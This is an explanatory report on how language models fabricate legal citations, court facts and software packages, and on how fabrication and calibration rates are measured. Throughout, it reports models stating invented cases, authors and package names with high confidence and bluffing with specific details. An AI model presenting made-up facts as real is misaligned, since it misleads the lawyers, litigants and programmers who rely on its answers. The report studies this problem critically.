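# Why AI fabrication concentrates in legal research, technical specifications and empirical claims

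## What are fabrication and calibration, and how are they measured?

Fabrication is output in which a language model presents an invented detail as real, such as a court case, software package, number, quotation or reference to an article. Researchers more often use the broader term *hallucination* for any plausible output that is false or unsupported. The best-known cases come from work that depends on exact details. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) recounts how a Manhattan lawyer became notorious in May 2023 for a brief that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT (*Mata v. Avianca*). *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that four large collections of scientific papers gained about 147,000 nonexistent references in 2025.

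Two people who each report a "hallucination rate" may have counted different things. Testing whether models fabricate most, and give the least warning, where mistakes do the most harm therefore requires checking how each rate was defined and calculated.

### How a model writes a citation

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), a large test of models on American case law, describes a language model to lawyers as a probability distribution over tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it sometimes picks less probable ones.

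The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts a vast body of text well. In post-training, they adjust those numbers further, often to reduce false answers. Neither stage gives the model a database of court decisions.

A legal citation such as *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644 (2015), gives two parties, a volume, a series of law reports, a page and a year. A model easily learns this regular format from the many citations in its training text. But no pattern connects these parties to volume 576, page 644, so the model must have retained that particular link to cite the case correctly. Where the link is weak or missing, the model still assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the most probable ones still look like a volume number. The model then produces a well-formed citation that matches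 no real case.

Two results from Dahl and colleagues show the difference. They gave four models the names and citations of Supreme Court cases and asked which court had decided them. The error rate never exceeded 0.5%, since the abbreviation "U.S." in a citation refers to a series that contains only Supreme Court decisions. When they gave only the name and asked for the citation, every model was wrong more than 60% of the time.

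In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same point with birthdays. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Einstein's birthday appears often in training text, and models seldom get it wrong. A true fact that appears rarely in the training data is a niche fact, and one that appears exactly once is a singleton.

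Many products now use retrieval, in which software searches for documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare this to an open-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?*, their test of commercial legal research tools. But the model still has to write the answer, and the search may return the wrong documents. When they asked the tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it returned a real case and attributed it to him.

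### False statements, invented sources and misused ones

An answer can be false without containing anything invented. Magesh and colleagues show Lexis+ AI presenting the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The tool linked to a real case, and the test was good law until then.

One kind of invented source is the package hallucination, a recommendation to install or import a software package that does not exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark for invented code, tested 17 models with a user's request for help with *dotenv-vault-lite*. The name sounds like a package on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers install code, but no such package exists. Sixteen of the models invented material in response. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, supplied an install command, a usage example,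 a list of options and a security tip. Churilov (2026) explains in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that package hallucinations create a security risk because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to run the install command.

The third kind of error is citing a real source for something it does not contain. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, gives a scientific example. A model described SimpleQA, a published set of factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the right paper with the right details. According to that paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time. *HALLUHARD* calls this a content-grounding failure, which means the source may exist but does not support the claim. It uses the term "reference failure" for a source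 that does not exist or is cited with the wrong details.

A true claim can still fail on grounding. Magesh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an answer that correctly says the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They call such an answer misgrounded and consider these errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because the reader has to open the source and understand it to detect them.

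The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, reproduces a reference in which the title is real and the venue is correct but every author is wrong. This is still a reference failure, even though parts of the reference are accurate. In code, a model may import the real library *pandas* and then call *read_jsonl*, a function that *pandas* lacks. This is an invented specific, even though the package exists.

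Companies have benefited from this looseness and may have exploited it. Magesh and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to reserve the word for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another applied it to plausible responses that are completely false. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would meet that standard.

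### Calibration and the several meanings of confidence

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of weather forecasting. On the days when a good forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains about 80% of the time. Likewise, 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated model makes with 80% confidence are true.

Suppose a model gives 100 citations, each at 90% confidence, and a librarian finds that 60 of them exist. Confidence is 90%, accuracy is 60%, and the gap is 30 percentage points. The model is overconfident. Now suppose it gives another 100 citations at 50% confidence, of which 45 exist. The gap in that group is 5 points. Calibration error is the average gap over groups of answers with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size:

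calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |confidence − accuracy|

For the 200 citations, the average gap is 17.5 points. Dahl and colleagues use ten groups and report the gap as a fraction, so an error of 0.19 means 19 points. In their proofs, Kalai and colleagues use a looser condition that requires a match at only one probability cut-off. A model could meet that condition and still have a large average gap.

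A model can have a small calibration error and still fabricate often. If it assigns 60% confidence to every citation and 60% of them exist, its calibration error is zero, but 40% of the citations are invented. Because every citation has the same score, readers can't use the scores to find the invented ones. The scores would help only if they were higher for real citations than for invented ones.

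Researchers can sometimes measure a model's confidence by directly reading the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart of these probabilities for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities matched accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. Confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice questions because each answer is a single letter. In ordinary prose, the same fact can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording is not the probability that the claim is true.

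A user can also ask the model how sure it is, and it may answer "90%". The model generates that figure token by token, just as it generates a citation, and the figure may not match the model's underlying probabilities.

A model also conveys confidence through tone, without giving a figure. The reply about *dotenv-vault-lite* included sensible advice to keep secret files out of shared code, which makes the invented material around it look competent. In another case from *Refusing the Impossible*, the model with the lowest hallucination rate of the 17 credited a nonexistent package to Microsoft. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". Readers who see only the prose can judge the model's confidence only by its tone, and they can learn little about that tone from evidence that the model's internal probabilities are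 well calibrated.

These distinctions matter because someone has to act on the model's confidence. Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know." A confidence threshold is the minimum probability of being right at which a model answers rather than abstains, and it should be higher when a mistake would do more harm. A fabrication-risk flag is a warning that a particular claim or passage is likely to be invented. Thresholds and flags are both unreliable when the confidence they are based on is wrong. An 80% threshold would have let through all 100 citations in the first example, including the 40 that do not exist.

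### Why rates from different studies do not line up

When a model can abstain, there are several valid ways to calculate its hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 30. It is wrong on 20% of all questions, 29% of the questions it attempted, and 40% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Researchers use all three denominators. The last can make a very accurate model look bad, since a model with 95 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 1 abstention would have a rate of 80%.

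Dahl and colleagues divide hallucinations by all questions and count an abstention as a non-hallucination, though abstentions were rare in their tests. In Churilov's measurements of invented packages, the choice of denominator changes the ranking. Among five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package mentioned, 5.02%, and the lowest per response, 2.15%, mainly because it refused, or returned no usable code for, 31.5% of the prompts. Those responses contribute no packages, so they lower the per-response rate without changing the per-package rate. Excluding them raises the per-response rate to about 3.1%, which puts the model in the middle of the five.

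The unit being scored matters as much as the treatment of abstentions. Fan and colleagues check single claims in law, research and medicine, but in coding they mark a whole response as hallucinated if it contains at least one fabrication. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning has a hallucination rate of 33.5% in law and 32.2% in coding, but because the units differ, these similar rates don't show that it is equally reliable in both. If one claim in ten is wrong and errors are independent, an answer with five claims has a 41% chance of containing at least one error.

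*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) presents two large audits of published papers side by side. Both drew on PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. Topaz and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet*, found a fabricated reference in one of every 277 papers in early 2026, or 0.36%. Zhao and colleagues found that 0.27% of references were fabricated in August 2025. These rates look similar, but the first is a share of papers and the second a share of references. As a share of references, the *Lancet* rate is about 0.004% (4,046 fabrications among some 97 million checked references), more than sixty times lower than Zhao's.

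Part of that gap comes from timing, because the *Lancet* total starts in January 2023, before most of the rise. Much of the rest probably comes from different definitions. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference only if it didn't match its digital identifier and its title was in no major database. Zhao and colleagues looked for titles without a match, treated the rate from before language models as the normal level of clerical error, and counted the excess as hallucination. Their method gives an estimate for a whole population of papers but can't show whether a particular reference is hallucinated.

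Both audits examined published reference lists, unlike experiments in which researchers ask a model for references and check them. Zhao and colleagues report that such experiments have found between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references to be invented. Published lists contain mostly references that people found themselves, and authors may have removed some of the false ones.

The numerator can also be wrong. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) shows that counting Python's standard-library modules as missing packages raises the average rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov lowered his own earlier figures by about a fifth after checking names against the live registries. Some of the names he had counted as invented belonged to packages that had appeared since his old lists, and others were correct import names that differ from the package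 name. *Testing Our Foundations* began with 464 suspicious references and kept 30 after conservative manual checking.

Some questions, such as those asking for a summary of a case's holding or facts, have no answer key. For these, Dahl and colleagues asked each model twice and counted the contradictions. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but matching answers can also be wrong, so the count gives only a lower bound on errors. A model's measured rate also depends on the questions chosen, and few question sets resemble everyday use. Dahl and colleagues drew cases at random from the federal courts, Fan and colleagues looked for hard material, and the *dotenv-vault-lite* request contains a false premise.

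### Three claims inside one

The idea that fabrication concentrates where stakes are high combines claims that need different evidence. One is that models fabricate more often in high-stakes fields. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same models comparable questions from several fields and use the same denominator to calculate each fabrication rate.

Another claim is about calibration, that the models' confidence is less accurate in those fields. This can be true even if the claim about frequency is false. Dahl and colleagues found that GPT-4 hallucinated least of the four models they tested, yet its calibration error was 0.190, compared with 0.057 for Google's PaLM 2 and 0.099 for the older GPT-3.5, both of which were wrong more often. All of these models are now several generations old, but there is no guarantee that the two measures move together in newer ones. Fields could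 differ in the same way. A model might fabricate less often in one field than in another, while its confidence gives less warning when it does.

The remaining claim, about harm, could be true even if frequency and calibration were the same in every field. An invented software package can lead a company to run a stranger's code on its machines, which is more harmful than an invented restaurant that wastes someone's evening. Harm also depends on whether anyone checks, and checking affects which fabrications become known. Opposing counsel has a strong reason to look up the cases in a brief, but hardly anyone looks up a wrong birthday in a private chat, so that error won't appear in any count of incidents.

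## How often do models invent law, and do they know when they do?

Published court decisions are convenient for testing a model's knowledge because each has a recorded court, author, citation and outcome. Dahl and colleagues used them in what they call the first systematic study of legal hallucination. They took 5,000 cases from each level of the American federal courts: the district courts, where most federal lawsuits begin, the courts of appeals, and the Supreme Court. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 more than 800,000 questions about these cases. The models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it measured the models' confidence as well as their errors, court by court.

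### What chatbots knew about court cases in 2023

The questions came in 14 kinds, from easy to hard. The easiest asked whether a case was real, which court decided it, what its citation was and who wrote the opinion. A middle group asked for details found in or near the text: whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision, a quotation from the opinion, a case it cited, and the year the Supreme Court later overruled it. The hardest asked about substance, such as the facts of a case, its central holding, or whether two cases agree.

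Nine of the 14 kinds of question had an answer on record, and Dahl and colleagues counted any mismatch with it as a hallucination. This definition is broader than fabrication, since it includes a model answering "affirmed" when the court reversed, which is an error but not an invention. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of questions by this measure and Llama 2 on 88%, with the other two models in between.

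Most error rates were close to 50%, no better than guessing, on whether a court had affirmed or reversed and on whether two Supreme Court cases agreed. On central holdings, GPT-4 contradicted itself for 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals cases, and those figures are lower bounds. Dahl and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on about 14% of general questions. On their legal questions, it did so between 22% and 88% of the time, depending on the question and the court. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty as well as subject, so this is only weak evidence that law is harder for models than general knowledge.

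With all questions pooled, the models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Among the courts of appeals, they did best on the Ninth, Second, Third and First Circuits, which cover much of the two coasts. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which surprised the researchers because lawyers generally consider it the most influential circuit.

Dahl and colleagues also scored each Supreme Court case's prominence by its place in the network of citations, where a case ranks high when other important cases cite it. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence. Errors were least common for cases from 1953 to 1969 and most common for the oldest and newest cases. When the models got the author of an opinion wrong, they named a few justices too often. Llama 2, for example, credited far too many opinions to Justice Joseph Story.

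These results don't show that models fabricate more when more is at stake. A landmark Supreme Court decision affects far more people than a district court ruling, and the models were most accurate about the landmarks. But someone with a case in a district court may need the local, little-cited decisions about which the models were least accurate. Dahl and colleagues conclude that the risk is highest for people with little money or no lawyer, who also have the most to gain from a free legal adviser. Error and harm can therefore coincide in law simply because ordinary disputes depend on obscure material.

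The wording of a prompt can completely change the result. Dahl and colleagues tried most questions both with and without worked examples in the prompt, and report little difference overall, except for quotations. When asked to quote from appeals and district court opinions, GPT-3.5 had a hallucination rate of zero without examples and 100% with them. No model could quote thousands of obscure opinions perfectly from memory, so GPT-3.5 was presumably refusing when it had no examples, and a refusal counts as a non-hallucination. The examples seem to have made it answer.

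### Questions with a false premise

People who are new to a legal problem often start from a mistaken idea of the law. To imitate this, Dahl and colleagues asked models about dissents by judges who had not dissented, and about the year in which the Supreme Court had overruled cases it had never overruled. They counted any answer that accepted the false premise as a hallucination.

GPT-4 treated 69% of the false Supreme Court dissents as real, and 84% of those in the courts of appeals. GPT-3.5, which did worse on ordinary questions, did so for 34% and 41%. But GPT-3.5 supplied a year for 82% of the false overrulings, compared with 53% for GPT-4. PaLM 2 accepted nearly every false premise of both kinds.

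Llama 2 accepted almost none, but this was because it often replied, wrongly, that the case or the judge did not exist. The same habit hurt it on ordinary questions. When the prompt included worked examples, the share of real cases it confirmed as existing rounded to zero. The other models tended to say that a case existed whether or not it was real. A lawyer who asks a chatbot whether its own citation is genuine therefore learns very little from the answer.

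### How well confidence matched accuracy

Dahl and colleagues estimated a model's confidence by recording its most probable answer to a question, drawing ten more answers at a higher temperature, and counting how many agreed with the first. If nine of the ten agreed, they took the model's confidence to be 90%. They compared these confidence scores with the share of answers that were right.

Llama 2 had by far the largest calibration error over all the questions, 0.421, and PaLM 2 had the smallest. All four models were overconfident. The averages hide large differences between questions, as GPT-4's results show. Each cell below gives GPT-4's error rate and then its calibration error, for prompts without worked examples.

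| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a real case? | 20%, 0.13 | 24%, 0.12 | 17%, 0.07 |
| Which court decided it? | 0%, 0.00 | 49%, 0.36 | 83%, 0.13 |
| What is its citation? | 62%, 0.11 | 73%, 0.14 | 61%, 0.10 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80%, 0.44 | 95%, 0.35 | 92%, 0.30 |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 40%, 0.20 | 49%, 0.17 | – |
| Do these two cases agree? | 46%, 0.37 | – | – |

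When asked who wrote an opinion, GPT-4 named the right Supreme Court justice 20% of the time. If it was consistently overconfident, its calibration error of 0.44 puts its average confidence at about 64%. That means it usually repeated the same name when asked again, even though the name was usually wrong. For the courts of appeals, its accuracy was 5%, and the same arithmetic puts its confidence at about 40%. Its confidence was lower where its accuracy was lower, which is some sign of self-knowledge, but it was still far too high.

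Dahl and colleagues conclude that calibration was worse for harder questions and for lower courts. GPT-4's results fit this only loosely. Its largest calibration error in the table is on authorship, one of the supposedly easy questions, and it was better calibrated on who wrote district court opinions than on who wrote Supreme Court ones. Dahl and colleagues have a good explanation for the authorship result, which is that the number of judges is limited and the models kept naming the famous ones.

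PaLM 2 gave the wrong citation for almost every appeals case, yet its calibration error on that question was only 0.004. Its ten further answers hardly ever matched the first, so its measured confidence was close to zero, as was its accuracy. That inconsistency was a sign that the model was guessing, but a chatbot user sees only one answer, with a volume and page number, and would have to ask again to find out that the answer changes.

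Llama 2, by contrast, repeated its mistakes. When it failed to confirm that a real case existed, it failed again in nearly every further answer. Its calibration error on this task was above 0.99, about as bad as the measure allows. Asking again would have made a user more confident in a false answer. Dahl and colleagues also tried to correct the models' overconfidence by rescaling their confidence scores afterwards, but problems remained.

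### Research tools that search first

Legal publishers offered retrieval as the remedy. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that it reduced hallucinations in the company's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested that product along with Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and included GPT-4 without search for comparison.

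They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 were about law that varies by time or place, such as points on which the courts of appeals disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

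The researchers pasted each question into the tools by hand and read the answers themselves. They classed an answer as hallucinated if it was false or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but lacked a supporting citation. An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct and properly supported, though it did not have to cover the whole question.

The three legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, all less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, at 65%. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two.

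Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, which makes its overall hallucination rate look better than it is. If at least 17% of all its answers were hallucinated and fewer than 40% were complete, then more than four in ten of its complete answers were hallucinated. A lawyer who reads only the complete answers would find errors at that higher rate.

An early version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool, and Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong product for general legal research. The objection has some merit, because Ask Practical Law AI searches only a library of guidance written by the company's editors, not the full body of cases and statutes. The researchers then ran the questions on Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which answered accurately more often than Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated more often.

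Magesh and colleagues point to several features of law to explain why searching did not solve the problem. Many legal questions can't be answered from a single document, because judges develop a rule over a series of opinions. A search engine looks for similar wording, but a passage with the right wording may come from the wrong state or from a decision that a higher court has since overturned. Even with the right documents, the model still has to combine facts, holdings and rules that specialists wrote for one another.

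These products went on sale between October 2023 and January 2024, so their scores do not describe what a law firm can buy today. More recent work tests whole documents instead of answers to research questions. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test of AI-written briefs run by Harvey, a legal AI company. The briefs could be damaging without citing any invented cases, because even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client had no need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

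### Agents that work in several steps

A legal agent is a model that plans a task, runs its own searches and builds an answer over several steps, which gives it more chances both to make mistakes and to correct them. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 18 such systems on 3,414 problems in Chinese law. The underlying models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are several generations newer than those in the earlier studies.

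Their definition of hallucination covers 27 kinds of error, only one of which is a non-existent statute or case. Others include citing the wrong paragraph, missing an exception, stating the wrong deadline, calling a search tool incorrectly and reaching a conclusion too early. A second model compared each agent's full working with a checklist that legal experts had reviewed, and marked the passage responsible for each error.

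The best system made at least one error in 89% of its runs, and the worst in almost 99%. These rates cover many kinds of error, not only fabrication, so comparing them with the 58% for GPT-4 would not show that agents had made things worse. A long piece of work rarely avoids every kind of error. On average, the best system committed about 28% of the kinds of legal error that could apply to a given problem. The problems were also unusually hard. Zhou and colleagues gave each closed question to six other models, four times each, and kept it only if every attempt failed.

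Of the correct answers to closed questions, 68% had at least one legal error in the working, and 37% had at least one procedural error, such as misreading a search result. The share with legal errors ranged from 61% to 78% across the systems, while the share with procedural errors ranged from 7% to 85%. A test that marks only the final answer would miss these errors, and so would a lawyer who checks only the conclusion before copying the reasoning into a letter.

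The judging model marks where each error occurs, so it can in principle distinguish an agent that fetched the wrong statute from one that fetched the right statute and misread it. The main results, however, give totals by kind of error, not by step. They suggest that better organisation reduces an agent's procedural errors without improving its knowledge of the law. GPT-5.4 made procedural errors in 46% of runs under one workflow and 67% under another, but its rate of legal errors was about 90% under both.

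Errors also clustered, with mistakes about deadlines appearing alongside mistakes about how to appeal or seek a remedy 2.8 times as often as they would by chance. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a common error as an early signal that a rarer one may be nearby. They did not measure the agents' confidence, so the study does not show whether low confidence would have given the same warning.

### Invented law in court

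Court decisions provide a separate record, based on real filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for an injured airline passenger used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's motion to dismiss. According to Charlotin's entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged the citations, the passenger's lawyers produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge falsely named on an opinion.

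A month before *Mata*, a court of appeal in Western Australia found that authorities cited by a man without a lawyer were "fictitious", and suspected that a chatbot had invented them.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches in Paris, started the database in 2025. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material and, as an exception, some in which AI use was only alleged. An entry may record a fine, a warning or no penalty. The database therefore counts decisions that mention the problem and omits invented citations that nobody noticed.

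The total has risen quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 at the end of 2025, with about 90% of the decisions from that year. Charlotin's own page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Robert's ABA Journal article of 23 November, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), gives the latest figure, 2,334.

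Robert also reports a fall during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools. He may be right, but part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 712 in the last days of 2025. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, Charlotin found roughly a quarter of the older cases after 2025 ended. Cases found late could also shrink or erase the 19% drop between the first and third quarters of 2026.

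Most of the people involved had no lawyer. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October 2026, of which 885 concerned self-represented parties and 587 involved lawyers. The entries with lawyers grew from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the date of the count. The share of people without lawyers is higher in Australia, at 81% of 295 cases in a different database, according to Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*.

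Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports the company LawDistrict's breakdown of 3,609 documented errors. Invented cases made up 53% and false quotations 20%, so nearly three-quarters of the errors were inventions. Misstated accounts of real cases made up another 26%. A nonexistent case is much easier for a judge or an opponent to spot than a misstated one, so these figures don't establish that models invent cases more often than they misstate them.

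The database is only weak evidence of which tools are to blame. Vaquill found a named tool in just 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About half of those listed ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 listed a product sold to lawyers. In April 2026, for example, Charlotin recorded a New York case with seven invented decisions, with LexisNexis listed as the tool, and a California case with three, with Lexis+ Protégé listed. These entries show that lawyers using specialist products still file invented cases, but not how often, because nobody knows how many filings prepared with those products had no invented cases.

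For the same reason, the database can't show how serious the problem is overall. Charlotin told Robert that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered". The consequences in individual cases can still be grave, particularly when the judge doesn't catch the invented law. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in a criminal case after a prosecutor's invented citations had ended up in it. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as responsible. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

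### Statutes, regulations and tax rules

Much legal work depends more on written rules than on cases. A tax adviser, for example, needs the right section, the current threshold and the date it took effect. The studies above provide less evidence about such details than about case law. Dahl and colleagues asked only about cases. Magesh and colleagues included statutes and rules, but their headline rates combine these with everything else, as do the headline rates for Chinese legal agents.

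Zhou and colleagues found that agents hallucinated in about 95% of runs on criminal procedure and 93% on civil law, but in 79% on constitutional law and 65% on legal theory. They suggest this is because criminal procedure and civil law demand exact provisions and deadlines, while theory has fewer precise details to get wrong. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the questions may have differed in difficulty.

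Repealed text is a particular problem because a model's training data can contain both the old and new versions of a rule. The closest measurement concerns overruled cases. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the year in which the Supreme Court had overruled each of 279 decisions, it was wrong 81% of the time without worked examples and 73% with them. A model could describe a decision's holding correctly and still be wrong about when it stopped being law, and repealed statutes raise the same difficulty.

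Court records contain far fewer invented rules than invented cases. Of 50 consecutive entries by Charlotin from January 2026, 47 record invented case law. Only two record an invented "legal norm", a label that appears to cover statutes and regulations, and one records a misstated norm. Even a British tax dispute from that month is listed for four invented cases. Lawyers in these disputes may have cited cases more often than statutes, so the count is weak evidence about whether models handle statutes better.

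Invented rules can also be harder to notice. Magesh and colleagues give an example in which Westlaw AI-Assisted Research quoted a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure on whether certain deadlines limit a court's power to hear a case. The Supreme Court had suggested the opposite in a 2004 decision on a related rule. Checking only that the Rules exist would not have revealed the error.

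## How often do models invent packages, functions and technical specifications?

Invented software packages are easier to count than invented law because a script can look up every name a model recommends in a public registry (npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python). *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) used this method on 16 models.

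### Nonexistent packages in 2024

The researchers built two sets of coding requests. One came from the most upvoted questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the other, they had the model Llama 2 write each request from the description of a popular package. They tested 14 models in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only, generating 576,000 code samples in total.

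An import statement names a module, and the name of the package that contains it may differ. Python code that imports *cv2*, for instance, needs the package *opencv-python*. The researchers therefore collected package names in three ways. They took some from install commands, which appeared in 7% of the output. They also gave each code sample back to the model and asked which packages the code required, and separately asked which packages the original task required.

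The models recommended 2.23 million packages, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) were not in the registries. These invented packages had 205,474 distinct names. Each code sample had almost four package names on average, so the 19.7% doesn't show how many samples contained an invented one.

OpenAI's GPT models, the only commercial ones in the test, invented 5.2% of the packages they recommended. The open models, which anyone can download, invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate overall, 3.59%, and the lowest rate among the open models was 13.63%. The open models were small enough to run on ordinary hardware, so their size may explain the gap as much as their openness does.

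Spracklen and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, because an attacker might already have registered some of the invented names, which would then count as real. Errors can also make rates too high, as when Churilov at first counted correct import names as inventions.

Few of the invented names were spelling mistakes. Of the 76,489 distinct names invented in the Python tests, 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name, while nearly half differed from the closest real name by six or more. Only 133 belonged to packages since deleted from PyPI, which the models could have remembered. A larger group, 8.7%, were real JavaScript packages recommended for Python.

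Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, measured the share of requests for which a model named at least one nonexistent package, so their percentages can't be compared with those above. They found that the rate depended on the programming language, the model's size and how specific the request was. They tested specificity by comparing ordinary requests with ones designed to induce an invention, so that result may have more to do with false premises than with detail. They also found that models with higher scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, tended to invent fewer packages.

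### Repeated names, and whether models recognise them

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times to see whether the inventions were random. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

Of these invented names, 43% would get the highest score on the confidence measure that Dahl and colleagues used for court cases, and asking the models again would not have shown that those names were invented.

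Changing how the software picks tokens didn't help much. Restricting it to the more probable tokens slightly raised the rate of invention. High temperatures raised it sharply, to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4 at the maximum setting, but lowering the temperature did not eliminate invented names. Many of these names must therefore be the model's most probable answer rather than a result of random sampling.

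The models did better when the researchers asked them directly whether a package was valid. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek correctly classified more than 75% of the package names in their own output, and GPT-4 Turbo was about as accurate on names from other models. CodeLlama failed because it called most names valid. Most of the legal models similarly tended to confirm any case they were asked about.

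A model can therefore recommend a package that it would reject if asked about it separately. But the test was probably easier than the problem a programmer faces. The models had recommended all the real packages in the test, so many were presumably well known, and well-known packages are easier to distinguish from invented ones than obscure packages are.

### Attempts to reduce the rate

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two open models. For retrieval, they added to each prompt five short statements about real packages that could help with similar questions. For self-checking, they asked the model whether the packages it had named were valid and, if it answered no, had it try again, up to five times. For fine-tuning, they trained the models further on answers from the earlier experiments, with the invented packages removed. The table gives the share of recommended packages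 that did not exist.

| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, probably because it classified most package names as valid. Fine-tuning reduced invented packages the most, but it made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's HumanEval score fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

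Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, later found a way to avoid most of that damage. They had a model write code, looked up its packages on PyPI, and trained it to make invented names less probable and real ones more probable, while keeping the rest of its output steady. They then altered the prompts to find more invented names and repeated the process. In a DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters, the rate fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, and the model kept its coding ability. However, the method treats any registered name as real, so if an attacker registers an invented name before the training, the model learns to recommend it more often.

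### Newer models

In April 2026 Churilov gave the prompts from the 2024 study to five newer models and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. OpenAI's models had roughly the same rate two years earlier. Between 2.15% and 3.39% of the newer models' responses included at least one invented package. Fan and colleagues found a far higher rate for GPT-5.2, but they used harder coding questions and counted fabrications of any kind.

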